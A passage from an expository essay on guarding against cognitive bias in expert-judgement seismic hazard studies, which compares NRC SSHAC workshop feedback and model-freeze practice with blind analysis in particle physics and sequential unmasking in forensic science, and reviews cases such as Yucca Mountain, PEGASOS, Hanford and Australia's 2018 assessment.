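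Any ranking of the issues could have a similar effect. Hanks and colleagues accept that discussing the most important issues early could anchor experts to a limited range of them, but report that this has not happened in practice, because experts do not adopt a single view without very good reason. Their experience is some evidence, but participants could easily miss a gradual narrowing of attention.

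#### Attachment and one-sided checking

Normalisation does little to reduce evaluators' attachment to their preliminary model, which comes largely from the work of building and defending it. It only partly prevents one-sided checking. Evaluators cannot question a total hazard they have not seen, but they may still question a branch whose relative effect surprises them and accept one that behaves as expected.

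Normalisation also makes some errors harder to notice. Suppose the analyst enters every earthquake rate ten times too high. The base case at 1 in 10,000 a year then takes the value that belongs at 1 in 100,000, which is 0.64 g, double the correct 0.32 g. The normalised base case is still 1.00. The alternative changes from 1.25 to 1.50 (0.96 divided by 0.64), but the evaluators have no particular reason to doubt that figure.

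Early sensitivity calculations may be more prone to such errors than the final ones. The NRC wants analysts to check them carefully but does not require formal quality assurance because it thinks that could discourage exploration. Someone who is not choosing the weights should therefore look at the actual hazard values.

The hazard analyst is the obvious person to normalise the results, but if the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design, the guidance says that the hazard analysts should not know the numerical results midway through the project either. Software could divide the results before displaying them, but then nobody would be able to notice that the hazard had doubled. A second analyst with no other role in the study could check the actual values and report only whether there was an error.

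### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have long worried about a similar problem. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes Richard Feynman on the researchers who measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan. If their value was far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake, but when they "got a number closer to Millikan's they didn't look so hard." *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same error in modern work, where experimenters stop looking for bugs once their result agrees with expectations.

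In a blind analysis, researchers finish their work without seeing the answer. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes an early example from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Physicists now usually add a secret number to the result in software.

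#### A hidden constant and a hidden sign

KTeV, an experiment at the American laboratory Fermilab, measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Physicists write this quantity as $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ and expected it to be between about 0.0001 and 0.001. The analysis program displayed

$$\text{hidden value} = \pm 1 \times \varepsilon'/\varepsilon + C,$$

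where the computer chose both the constant $C$ and the sign at random and kept them secret.

Suppose $C$ was 0.0050 and the sign was negative. A true result of 0.0020 would appear as 0.0030. If a correction raised the true result to 0.0023, the displayed value would fall to 0.0027. The researchers would see that the correction had changed the result, but not whether it had raised or lowered it. Roodman reports that they removed the blinding only a week before announcing the result.

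Hiding the direction made it harder to evaluate systematic errors, which shift a result consistently one way. Golub quotes a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman, which reports that KTeV had to reveal the sign earlier than planned so that researchers could fully evaluate these errors. Normalisation has the advantage of leaving the direction visible, since evaluators trying to understand why a branch matters will usually need to know whether it raises or lowers the hazard.

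#### The muon experiment

A later Fermilab experiment, Muon g-2, used several layers of blinding. It measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, by timing an oscillation in the particle data. Before each period of data collection, someone set the main clock slightly wrong, by a secret amount within a range of 25 parts per million. Only two people, both from outside the collaboration, knew the true setting, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022).

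The researchers locked the clock away, and independent Fermilab scientists checked it every week. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) explains that the total hidden shift was deliberately larger than the gap of 2.4 parts per million between the previous measurement and theory, so the analysts could not tell whether their result was approaching the previous measurement or the theoretical value.

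Five teams analysed the data, and each also had its own unknown software offset, so they could not adjust their results to match one another. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) reports that they switched to a common secret offset only after completing their analyses and an independent review. They could then compare results while the true value remained hidden. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), the collaboration removed the last offsets only after deciding to publish.

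This arrangement required outside keepers, locked equipment and regular checks. It could also hide a disagreement between teams until each had finished its analysis.

#### Whether blinding is worth the cost

Golub thinks the drawbacks of blinding in physics outweigh its benefits. Blinding can hamper the search for systematic errors, and the evidence that bias has affected physics results is thin. Klein and Roodman themselves wrote that they could not say conclusively whether it had.

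Roodman's best statistical example is a set of measurements of the relative lifetimes of B mesons, another kind of particle. If the stated uncertainties are right, the results would agree at least this closely by chance only 1.5% of the time. That is suspicious, but one set chosen from the many published proves little, and overstated uncertainties could also explain the close agreement.

The evidence of bias is no more direct for hazard studies, but normalisation is also much easier to apply. It doesn't require altering a clock, and evaluators still see the relative results.

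### Hiding a measurement and hiding a consequence

The comparison with physics is limited because a physicist's hidden number is a measurement, whereas the hidden hazard is a consequence of the evaluators' own judgements. Hiding the hazard usually withholds no evidence about which branch is right, unless the team has observations to compare it with.

For the same reason, revealing the hazard does not test the judgements. When the Muon g-2 researchers unblinded their first result, it agreed with an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Evaluators who see 0.32 g, however, learn only what their model implies. If that value agrees with an earlier hazard study, it may be because both used the same earthquake catalogue.

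Physicists also usually remove the blinding when the analysis is complete. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step. In *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022), researchers testing gravity's effect on atomic clocks drew their secret offset from a range about ten times as wide as the expected effect, and changed nothing after removing it.

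Klein and Roodman are less strict, and see no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind, but they still treat changes after unblinding as exceptions. Hazard evaluators, by contrast, see the actual values while they are still expected to revise their model, so normalisation delays the opportunity for bias but does not remove it.

A closer parallel comes from researchers who combine many experiments' results to predict part of the muon's magnetism. Like hazard evaluators, they have to decide how to use data that others have collected. *Muon g-2* (2024) describes a blinding scheme for this work that gives each category of data its own secret offset. Once the researchers have combined the data in every category, a designated "blinder" replaces the separate offsets with a common one, which allows further checks before the researchers see the final result.

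Under this scheme, researchers cannot see the full effect of a new dataset or a change in the analysis until they remove the blinding. Hazard evaluators could not work that way, because they need to know early which changes matter. The scheme prevents researchers from discovering the offsets by accident, but they can still remove the blinding on purpose. Normalisation has the same weakness, because an evaluator who has the model's inputs and a hazard program can calculate the hidden value at any time.

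## Safeguards from the first workshop to the final calculation

Normalised results protect evaluators only until they see the actual hazard, and do little to reduce their attachment to a preliminary model. SSHAC studies therefore use several other safeguards, many of which depend on the order in which evaluators receive information. The table follows the schedule for a Level 3 study in NRC's 2018 guidance and gives the main bias each stage can reduce.

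| Stage | Hazard results the evaluators see | Main bias it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop 1 | Normalised sensitivities from a rough model | Anchoring on an early hazard value |
| Workshop 2 | No new results needed | Preference for familiar models |
| Workshop 3 | Actual hazard and sensitivities for the preliminary model | Overconfidence and unstated assumptions |
| Revision | More feedback if the changes are large | Attachment to the preliminary model |
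| Panel briefing and model freeze | None for the final model | Adjusting the model to its final result |

### Workshop 1: setting priorities

Some safeguards start before anyone calculates a hazard. The peer review panel reviews the project plan, including the membership of the technical integration teams. NRC advises against letting one organisation dominate a team. It also recommends documenting participants' potential conflicts of interest, which do not necessarily disqualify them. According to NRC's 2012 guidance, the experts who updated the volcanic hazard study at Yucca Mountain had to disclose their affiliations, business relationships, research funding and anything else that might look like a conflict.

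At Workshop 1, the study's leaders explain the rules and introduce the subject of cognitive bias. The hazard analyst then presents the normalised sensitivities, and the leaders can add what has mattered at other sites. The 2012 guidance says leaders should run these early calculations, while the 2018 guidance says only that they may. Without them, there is no early hazard value, but the team must set its priorities from experience elsewhere.

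Once the participants have listed the issues that matter to the hazard, resource experts present the available data. These experts often start interpreting the data too, and the leaders should try to limit this. NRC accepts that the line between data and interpretation is unclear. For example, a seismic reflection profile, which is an image of underground layers, may already include faults that somebody has drawn on it. The restriction is still useful because evaluators could anchor on the first interpretation they hear if it is presented without an alternative.

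The team can also ask for new data at this stage. NRC wants new studies finished before Workshop 3 if possible, and no later than the final model. Another advantage of asking early is that the evaluators choose what to investigate before they know whether the hazard is inconveniently high.

### Workshop 2: hearing competing models

At Workshop 2, where proponents defend competing models, the leaders should schedule opposing views together and ask each proponent about the model's uncertainties, weaknesses and support among other specialists. If a proponent cannot attend, a leader should present the missing view. Leaders should also help proponents who present poorly, so that evaluators do not judge a model by how well it is presented. The panel checks the list of speakers in advance and can suggest others.

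Under the NRC's 2012 guidance, teams should start with all the models and remove one only when they have a strong case against it, instead of building up a list of models they already consider suitable. An evaluator who has never used a model then needs a reason to leave it out.

NRC considers Workshop 2 the most important time to remind evaluators about bias, because they are about to build their model. The experiments on anchoring give little reason to expect the reminder itself to help much.

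Between Workshops 2 and 3, the team builds the preliminary model in several working meetings, which usually last three to five days each. One or two panel members may observe but do not take part in the technical work. If the leaders have kept to the schedule, the evaluators choose the model's first complete set of weights before seeing the actual hazard. These weights are therefore the best baseline for detecting any later influence from the hazard.

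### Workshop 3: seeing the hazard and facing the reviewers

Before Workshop 3, the team summarises its preliminary model in a hazard input document, which gives the analyst the earthquake sources, the branches, their weights and the necessary data files. It omits the reasons for the weights because the calculation does not need them. The evaluators check the document before the analyst receives it, so that nobody has to guess what an ambiguous entry means.

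At the workshop, the evaluators present their model, and the analyst presents the actual hazard and the sensitivities. Panel members, who could only observe the formal sessions of the earlier workshops, now question the evaluators directly. In a Level 3 study, the panel has to challenge the model because the evaluators have built it together and NRC does not expect them to challenge it at the workshop. If the panel had to wait for the draft report, it might raise a serious objection only after the team had finalised its model.

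The order of the sessions also matters, and it would be safer for reviewers to examine the team's reasons before seeing the hazard results. Both versions of the guidance describe presenting the models first and the hazard results second, but the 2012 guidance also suggests a timetable with hazard feedback in the mornings and the panel's questions in the afternoons. Reviewers would then know which branches raise the hazard, and by how much, before they asked whether the team's reasons were sound.

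### Revising and freezing the model

After Workshop 3, the team revises its model at one or more working meetings. NRC says that significant revisions may require another round of feedback, and that large regional studies may benefit from several rounds.

The decision to hold another round of revisions should depend on how much the model has changed, not on whether the team likes the hazard. Suppose the preliminary hazard at the invented site is 1.3 in 10,000 and the sponsor's reactor needs 1.0 or below. Each honest revision is equally likely to raise or lower the hazard by 0.3. A team that always makes three revisions has a 50% chance of finishing at 1.0 or below. A team that makes up to three, but stops as soon as it reaches 1.0, has a 62.5% chance. Both teams' results average 1.3, but the second team is more likely to give the sponsor a low enough hazard, even though every revision is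 honest. Leaders could prevent this by stating in the project plan how large a change will trigger another round.

The team then completes the final hazard input document and briefs the panel on the final model, sometimes over several days. The analyst has not yet run the final hazard calculations, so the panel can examine the final weights before anyone knows exactly what hazard they produce. NRC suggests that work on the model should officially end when the team delivers the document to the analyst. This prevents evaluators from changing a weight because they dislike the final hazard or find it awkward to explain in the report.

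The freeze cannot stop evaluators from aiming at a result they can already predict. In the earlier reactor example, evaluators who have seen the hazard under each model can work out which weights will exactly meet the requirement. A real tree is harder to calculate by hand, but evaluators can still use the sensitivities to see which changes would bring the hazard close to a target.

The guidance is also inconsistent about when the freeze takes effect. Its text requires the team to complete the final document before the briefing, but its summary of essential steps lists finalising the models after the briefing. If the panel finds a weak argument during the briefing, the team may need to reopen the model. A clear rule could require any change after the briefing to be documented with a new version of the document, a written reason and, if the final calculations are already done, both sets of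 results. The rule should apply equally to corrections that raise the hazard and those that lower it.

### How Level 4 differs

A Level 4 study follows the same sequence of workshops, and the panel has the same role. Evaluators build their separate logic trees mostly in individual meetings with the technical facilitator/integrator, who must make sure useful information reaches everyone. At Workshop 3, the evaluators also question one another. NRC says that narrow distributions with little overlap should prompt a discussion of the reasons.

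Separate trees limit the effect of one biased evaluator. Suppose five evaluators with equal weights each start with a mean hazard of 1.3 in 10,000, and one drifts to 0.8 after seeing an outside figure. The combined mean falls only to 1.2. But if all five see the actual hazard, know that the reactor needs a hazard of 1.0, and drift to that value, the combined mean falls to 1.0, as it would if a Level 3 team drifted there. Working separately protects evaluators from each other's influence more than from a number they have all seen.

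Level 4 leaves a better record of individual reasoning, because each evaluator writes a report on the final model and the project publishes these reports together. A Level 3 report describes a single model that the whole team has endorsed, so readers may not be able to tell whose judgement changed.

### Whether evaluators should see the actual hazard

NRC's advice on disclosure has been inconsistent since 2012. In its chapter on the essential steps, the 2012 guidance recommends showing actual hazard values at Workshop 3 because evaluators may need them to finalise their models. It acknowledges that these values could distract an evaluator who wants a "conservative" estimate or one that meets a set design level. A later chapter, on practical implementation, says that using normalised results "until the final assessments are made" can offer a very important advantage, because outside figures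 can also act as anchors. Evaluators make their final assessments after Workshop 3, so a project that shows them the actual values there cannot get the full advantage.

The 2018 guidance keeps the recommendation to show actual values at Workshop 3 but drops the phrase about final assessments. Its warning about feedback now refers to "unintentional" rather than "motivational" biases, and it no longer mentions the evaluator who wants a conservative result. It still says that evaluators and hazard analysts should not know the numerical results "mid-project" if the sponsor has already chosen a reactor with a certified design spectrum. It also encourages leaders to present hazard information in a way that keeps teams from anchoring on particular numbers.

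The NRC intended the 2018 document to replace the earlier guidance for new studies. However, documents in this series are not legally binding, so a study's leaders can choose a stricter schedule if they explain why.

#### The case for showing it

Actual values can reveal errors that cancel out in normalised results, and they allow comparisons with observations such as balanced rocks. They can also help a ground-motion team model the soil at a site, which requires knowing roughly how strong the shaking will be. Soft soil often amplifies weak shaking more than strong shaking, because it deforms and absorbs more energy as the shaking grows.

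Disclosure also supports the evaluators' ownership of the model. They must defend it, and it would be strange to accept responsibility for it before learning what hazard it predicts. If they first saw the hazard after the freeze and noticed an unintended combination of branches, they would have to reopen a model that the panel had already examined.

#### The case for withholding it

After Workshop 3, evaluators choose the weights that determine the final hazard. Hiding the actual hazard until that workshop protects the provisional weights, but evaluators then see it just before they make their most important decisions. They are at least as tempted late in a project to aim for an outside figure, such as a certified design spectrum, and the consequences of missing it are, if anything, more immediate by then.

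Several benefits of disclosure are available in other ways. Evaluators can set priorities without seeing actual values, and NRC limits feedback to that purpose. A separate analyst can look for errors, as suggested in the discussion of normalisation. The ground-motion team can learn that the relevant shaking lies between, say, 0.1 and 0.5 g without learning the annual frequency of each value.

Even a test against observations may not require full disclosure. In the earlier example, a boulder had a 61% chance of surviving under model A and an 8% chance under model B. To update the weights, the evaluators need only the ratio of these probabilities, which is

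$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-2.5}} = e^{2} \approx 7.4.$$

A separate analyst could report this ratio, and the evaluators could raise model A's weight from 0.6 to 0.92 without seeing the hazard. Someone who knew how much shaking would topple the boulder could work backwards from the ratio to the hidden hazard values, but would have to do so deliberately.

Whether the evaluators should see the hazard therefore depends on what they alone can do with it. Their main advantage is that they know the model best and may spot a strange result that an outside analyst would accept. But they could do this late in the process, after recording their judgements.

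#### Whether the positions are compatible

The 2018 recommendations are easiest to reconcile if the fixed reactor design is an exception to the usual practice at Workshop 3. The alternative is to assume that "mid-project", which the guidance does not define, ends when Workshop 3 begins. The warning would then stop applying just before the evaluators chose their final weights, which would defeat much of its purpose.

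The warning is difficult to apply to hazard analysts, even as an exception, because NRC itself describes them as performing all the hazard calculations and usually presenting the results at Workshops 1 and 3. A project with a fixed design would need a separate person to run or check the calculations, and would need to keep that person out of discussions of the weights.

In other projects, the leaders could show actual values between Workshop 3 and the freeze, once the evaluators have recorded a nearly final set of weights. Forensic scientists have developed a similar approach.

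### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which a forensic examiner receives information. The examiner judges the evidence and records that judgement before receiving context that could bias it. A fingerprint examiner, for example, would describe the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may be able to revise the description later, but the record shows what changed and when.

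DiCiro and Sreenivasan propose an expanded version for forensic mental health, which is closer to hazard evaluation than fingerprinting is. An evaluator assessing whether a defendant is competent to stand trial must answer at least five questions, including whether the person has a mental disorder, understands the proceedings and can assist a lawyer. Each answer depends on further judgements, so bias can enter at many points, much as it can at the forks of a logic tree.

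Staff may write in a referral note that they suspect the defendant of faking symptoms. DiCiro and Sreenivasan warn that this can lead the evaluator to prioritise signs of faking and overlook genuine illness. An early comment that the hazard "looks high" could similarly lead a team to look for weaknesses in the branches that raise it.

The comparison is imperfect. A witness's statement has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, whereas hazard sensitivities help evaluators decide where to work. A hazard team could not finish all its judgements before receiving any feedback. It could, however, receive the most useful and least biasing information first:

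1. The evaluators record their preliminary weights, with a short reason for each.
2. The panel questions the model and writes down its main concerns.
3. The analyst presents normalised results for the preliminary model.
4. The evaluators revise the model and record a nearly final set of weights.
5. The analyst reveals the actual hazard.
6. The evaluators record any further changes separately, with the evidence for each and its effect on the hazard.

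Suppose the evaluators of the invented site cut model B's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 in step 4, because many of its recordings come from softer ground. This lowers the mean hazard from 1.3 to 1.1 in 10,000. In step 6, after seeing the actual hazard, they cut the weight again, to 0.2, which lowers the mean to 0.9. The panel would know that the evaluators had already accounted for the soft ground in step 4, and could ask what new evidence justified the second cut. Under the usual schedule, the panel would see only a change from 0.4 to 0.2 with a plausible reason.

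This sequence would probably require another meeting and delay the discovery of some errors. The argument for it rests on logic and the forensic parallel, not on trials with hazard teams. But it would add little work to a study that already includes three workshops and many working meetings, and evaluators would see the actual hazard while they could still act on it. If the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design, step 5 should wait until after the freeze.

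### Written reasons and the audit trail

Evaluators have to justify the weights they give and the models they leave out. The final report must cover models with zero weight as well as those in the logic tree, which makes it harder for a team to drop an inconvenient model quietly. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States also produced tables listing all the data the evaluators had considered and showing which they had used and how heavily they had relied on them.

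The timing of an evaluator's written reason can matter as much as its content. The team prepares most of the final report after freezing the model, when the evaluators have known the preliminary hazard for some time. They may sincerely give the best argument for a weight without remembering how they arrived at it. Data tables from the evaluation phase are more informative about bias if the team completed them before Workshop 3.

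#### The advice against detailed documentation

NRC advises teams not to document preliminary models in detail in the project report, so that evaluators do not become attached to them. The concern is reasonable, but the advice makes another bias harder to detect. Without a record of the evaluators' reasons from before Workshop 3, a reviewer cannot tell whether the evaluators thought of an argument before or after they saw the hazard results.

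The gap also makes it harder to answer one of the questions NRC lists for regulators to consider when they review a study, which is how evaluators used sensitivity studies to refine branches or weights. A regulator who has only the final model and its justification would have to rely on the evaluators' memories.

#### What the preliminary hazard input document preserves

The preliminary hazard input document fills part of the gap, provided the project keeps it. It gives the exact weights the analyst used for the Workshop 3 results. A reviewer can compare it with the final document and list every weight that changed, and an analyst can calculate how much each change raised or lowered the hazard. This is enough to reveal a suspicious pattern, such as nearly all the changes lowering the hazard.

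The comparison cannot explain the pattern, because neither document contains reasons, but other records help. The evaluators explain their technical reasons when they present the preliminary model at Workshop 3. The panel sends written comments after each workshop, the team's leaders reply in writing, and the comments and replies become part of the project record. But these exchanges will mostly cover points that the panel questioned. If an evaluator had an unspoken doubt about model B before the workshop, that doubt may not appear in any record.

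A short, dated note for each important fork would repair most of the remaining damage. For the invented site, it might read: "Model B, 0.4. Fits large earthquakes well. Many recordings from soft ground, effect not yet checked." The note takes a minute to write, so evaluators should become much less attached to it than to a polished chapter. In the randomised trial of academic reviewers described earlier, those who had recorded initial scores showed no significant tendency to stick to them. The panel member who observes a working meeting could take the notes to spare the evaluators the work.

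This approach is compatible with NRC's advice, which discourages detailed documentation only in the project report. The project could keep the notes separately and publish them with the two hazard input documents when the study is complete.

### Whether reviewers share the bias

Technical challenge can expose overconfidence, unstated assumptions and weak arguments. It also gives evaluators a reason to prepare a proper defence of their weights. If an evaluator repeatedly fails to be impartial and does not improve, NRC expects the team's leader to arrange to have that person removed.

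Reviewers can have the same biases they look for in evaluators. They attend Workshop 3, see the same hazard values as the evaluators, and often know the same earlier studies. NRC asks the panel's chair to remind members to watch for bias in themselves as well as in the evaluators. However, if everyone at the workshop expects a hazard of about 1.0 in 10,000, a model that gives 1.3 may attract more questions than one that gives 0.9. The evaluators would then receive one-sided criticism, and even well-reasoned replies could move the hazard towards the shared expectation.

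Adding reviewers does not solve this problem. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 40% chance of noticing an unjustified change. The chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. If the hazard looks so reasonable in half of all cases that none of them thinks to check, the chance falls to about 46%, and adding more reviewers could never raise it above 50%.

For the same reason, agreement between evaluators and reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears. DiCiro and Sreenivasan make a similar point about forensic evaluators, whose close agreement may reflect pressures they all face. NRC's preference for consensus could hide this problem in a hazard study. The 2012 guidance urges panels to avoid ending a project with a minority view, but says they should document one clearly if it remains. Panel members usually draft their joint comments immediately after each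 workshop. If they first wrote separate notes, the chair could see which concerns several people had raised independently.

The panel's limited task gives some protection, because reviewers don't usually need to know the hazard to judge whether the evaluators have justified a weight. A panel of five could ask two members to skip the hazard session at Workshop 3 and submit their questions about the model first. The other three could check whether the feedback was adequate and whether the revisions were one-sided. Reviewers who do see the hazard could also choose which branches to examine by the size of their effect, and question as many that lower the hazard as raise it.

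Keeping reviewers socially apart from the evaluators may reduce friendly persuasion, but it does not remove the influence of a number that everyone saw on the same slide. The 2012 guidance suggests that organisers might put the review panel in a separate hotel or at a separate table for meals, but warns that this could prevent reviewers from observing useful discussions. The 2018 version of the passage instead suggests discussing apparent conflicts of interest openly at the start.

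### Limits on sponsors and observers

Sponsors have the clearest interest in the result. After the study begins, NRC allows them only to communicate changes to the schedule or deliverables and to answer questions. All communication with sponsors goes through the project manager, who should leave technical questions to the study's technical leader.

These rules restrict what sponsors can do more than what they can know or reveal. The sponsor's representatives attend the workshops as observers, so they see the actual hazard at Workshop 3. Leaders often invite observers to ask questions or comment at the end of the day. A representative could then mention that the reactor's certified design is only 0.30 g. The comment might be innocent and true, but it would give the evaluators an outside figure just before they revised their weights. Observers from the regulator could have a similar effect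 by expressing surprise at a result.

Observers also make the process more credible, and NRC strongly recommends that regulators attend. Leaders could keep these benefits by asking observers to put their comments on hazard values in writing. The project manager could then pass on questions about possible errors but hold back any comment that mentions a preferred or expected result until after the freeze.

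The sponsor could also influence the evaluators through the project manager, whom it appoints. The manager arranges the contracts for the evaluators and reviewers, attends the working meetings and reports regularly to the sponsor. A manager can follow every rule and still let the team know that the sponsor is worried. Limiting progress reports to the schedule, the budget and completed tasks until the freeze would reduce this risk.

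Sponsors also decide whether to pay for new data. They may be more willing to fund a study that could rule out an active fault than one that could reveal another. Each study might be impartial, but the choice of studies would still favour a lower hazard estimate. A list of all the studies the evaluators requested, including those the sponsor declined to fund, would let the panel check for this bias.

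## What completed hazard studies show

The direct way to look for bias in a real project would be to compare each weight before and after the hazard feedback, along with the reason for any change. Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because evaluators are supposed to revise their models after feedback, so a change alone does not indicate bias, and they may leave a weight unchanged because they are attached to the preliminary model. Hanks and colleagues describe six Level 3 and 4 projects but do not give the preliminary and final weights for any of them. Project accounts give more information about what feedback the evaluators received, when they received it and what they thought of it afterwards.

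### Yucca Mountain

The volcanic hazard study at Yucca Mountain used the SSHAC process to estimate the chance of volcanic activity affecting the planned repository. The project selected ten experts from 70 candidates for the original study, which finished in 1996. A later magnetic survey found signs of possible unknown volcanic centres beneath the sediments west of the mountain. The Department of Energy and the NRC agreed on better surveys, drilling and dating. Eight experts then made completely new assessments in a four-year study that ended in 2008.

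Examples in NRC's 2012 guidance show that these experts received feedback on recurrence rates and on the annual probability and its uncertainty. They therefore saw the calculated hazard itself, not only relative effects, while they could still change their assessments.

The project did not require a record of what the feedback changed. NRC guidance for the nuclear-waste programme had called for the experts' first judgements to be recorded in full and the reasons for any revision to be "scrupulously documented". Hanks and colleagues report that the Department of Energy took exception to this and required only the final evaluations. They defend the decision, arguing that explaining every change could anchor the experts and discourage them from learning.

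The 2012 guidance also compares the calculated results of the 1996 and 2008 studies. This comparison is a poor test of whether the process gives repeatable answers, because the second study had new data from drilling, which could make the results differ, and the same facilitators, which could make them similar.

#### A result that changed later models

In one documented case, a study's hazard result did lead experts on a different study to change how they built models. An earthquake study of Yucca Mountain, finished in 1998, produced extremely large ground motions when analysts extended it to an annual frequency of 1 in 100 million. The PEGASOS experts in Switzerland responded by including maximum possible ground motions for rock and soil in their models. The Department of Energy funded a five-year research programme on extreme shaking.

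The large values come from the upper tail of the ground-motion model. At the earlier example site with one earthquake every 50 years, the 1-in-10,000-year shaking was about 2.6 standard deviations above the median. The 1-in-100-million-year shaking, which only one earthquake in two million would exceed, is about 4.9 standard deviations above it. With a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm of ground motion, the shaking rises from about 4.7 times the median to almost 19 times. Nobody has enough recordings to check the shape of the distribution that far out.

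A maximum on ground shaking makes physical sense because rock and soil can transmit only so much shaking before they fail. The research programme also looked for independent evidence, including fragile geological structures. But the search for a maximum began because a result looked too high, and a maximum can only lower the estimated hazard. The case is therefore consistent with both proper use of feedback and one-sided checking, which can occur together.

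### PEGASOS

PEGASOS covered four Swiss nuclear plants and took four years. Four teams of three experts assessed earthquake sources, five experts individually assessed ground motion, and four more experts assessed how the ground at each site would alter the shaking. The feedback included a sensitivity analysis for the five ground-motion experts and a plot of how much each source issue contributed to the total uncertainty.

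The participants complained mainly that this feedback came too late. Julian Bommer, one of the ground-motion experts, told a review workshop in 2008 that the biggest change they would have requested was "earlier and more detailed feedback on sensitivities in the hazard calculations". By the time it arrived, they had spent a disproportionate amount of time on secondary issues. Another ground-motion specialist, Kenneth Campbell, said continual feedback was essential but projects did not always provide it.

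These comments are good evidence that too little feedback does harm, but weaker evidence about whether that harm outweighs the risk of bias. Experts can easily remember months of wasted work but may never notice that feedback has shifted the weights they assigned.

Some participants wanted feedback in real time, which would require a simplified hazard model. Specialists later built such models for Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS that cut calculation times by a factor of about 100. A fast model would help evaluators find the important branches, but it would also make aiming for a particular hazard result much easier. Limiting the live display to normalised results would keep most of the benefit.

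#### Criticism from a nuclear plant

Klügel (2005), in *Expert Judgement Methods*, argues that PEGASOS "failed to provide results meaningful for decision making". Klügel worked for the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland and so had an interest in the outcome, but three of the paper's criticisms are relevant to feedback.

Klügel wants decision makers to judge an expert study partly by whether it gives them a robust basis for a decision, and complains that SSHAC studies can produce distributions too flat to use. A plant owner can reasonably object to a result too uncertain to act on, but evaluators who applied this standard during a study would have a motive to narrow their distributions regardless of the evidence.

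The lecture also criticises how hard it was to compare PEGASOS with earlier work. The project developed ground-motion models for mixed soil conditions and then converted them to rock, using a different reference stiffness from a comparable study by the Swiss Seismological Service. Klügel writes that reviewers of some studies had the impression that the set-up was meant to prevent comparison with earlier results. During a project, such an obstacle can keep outside results from biasing the evaluators. Once they have frozen the model, it only makes the study harder to check, so the analysts should then also publish results for the older reference conditions.

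Klügel still demands that experts' probabilities be open to comparison with observations, at least in principle. Hanks and colleagues concede that a study can "prove" to a regulator only that its participants followed a structured, documented process, but they still believe that Level 3 and 4 studies give the best possible hazard results. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a good process is worth without a direct test than about whether such a test exists.

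Bommer replied to the Swiss plants' long campaign that their older hazard curve had left out ground-motion variability. This is a strong answer to the charge that PEGASOS's hazard estimates were simply too high, but it does not address the complaint about comparability.

### Hanford

At Hanford, early sensitivity results led to new research, as the guidance intends. After Workshop 1 in July 2012, the technical integration teams chose seven new studies and ranked them by how much uncertainty each could remove for its cost and duration. Three concerned earthquake sources, particularly the Yakima folds, long ridges that may have active faults beneath them. The geologists gave priority to Rattlesnake Mountain, the largest fold and the closest to the nuclear facilities. The other four studies concerned ground motion, including whether a deep basin of sediment beneath the basalt amplifies shaking.

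Coppersmith and colleagues explain that the fold studies were to measure the rate of recent uplift "or lack of uplift", so the findings could have raised or lowered the hazard. The teams planned these studies more than a year before Workshop 3 in November 2013, where analysts were due to present the hazard for the preliminary model, so they could not have chosen the studies in response to that result.

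The schedule left about two months between Workshop 3 and the January 2014 working meeting, where the teams would finalise their models. Coppersmith and colleagues published their account in August 2013, so it describes the planned feedback but not its effects.

However, the project's ground-motion team was writing "white papers" that could help a later researcher. A team at Thyspunt, a proposed nuclear site in South Africa, had done the same before. Each paper describes one technical issue, the competing models and the team's proposed approach. Any paper completed before Workshop 3 records reasoning that the preliminary hazard results could not have influenced. A researcher could compare it with the final report to see which arguments appeared only later, although the paper may not include exact weights.

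### Australia's 2018 assessment

In Australia's 2018 national seismic hazard assessment, which was not a SSHAC study, experts chose weights without knowing what effect the weights would have. Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, invited 17 experts to two workshops, where they weighted alternative models by how strongly they believed in each. The organisers also gave the experts calibration questions and used the scores to decide how much each expert's answers should count.

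*Reflections on the NSHA18* (Allen, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the calculated peak accelerations with a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years were on average 72% lower than the values in the building code. A fall of that size would lower a town's value from 0.10 g to 0.028 g.

Before the experts weighted the ground-motion models, they received some feedback from tests against recordings, though these tests left out some key Australian data. But the effects of their choices on the final hazard were not evident at the workshops, according to Allen and colleagues, so the experts could hardly have steered the result towards or away from a 72% fall.

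Revised earthquake magnitudes changed the hazard more than the source-model weights did. Geoscience Australia had corrected the magnitudes of many earthquakes from before 1990, some by half a unit or more, because observatories had used unsuitable formulas. Under the Gutenberg–Richter relation with $b = 1$, lowering every magnitude by 0.5 divides the number of earthquakes above any given magnitude by $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. The actual corrections were less uniform and, together with a conversion to a modern magnitude scale, generally reduced the hazard by a factor of two or less. The agency made this decision outside the workshops, and it became one of the most controversial parts of the assessment. Feedback limited to the weights would not have shown its effect.

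#### What the experts could not see

Working without hazard results had a drawback. The experts gave most weight to calculating the $b$-value, which sets the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones, over very large regions. A strong minority wanted a separate value for each source zone. Later work partly supported the minority, because a few areas with many earthquakes had dominated the regional values. An alternative map of $b$-values changed the calculated ground motion by up to a factor of two in parts of Queensland, although the difference across the country was generally less than 0.02 g.

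The experts could have found this problem without seeing the hazard results. On average, the alternative map also matched the earthquake rates in individual zones better, so a plot of predicted and observed rates could have revealed the weakness, and it would not have given the experts a hazard value to aim for.

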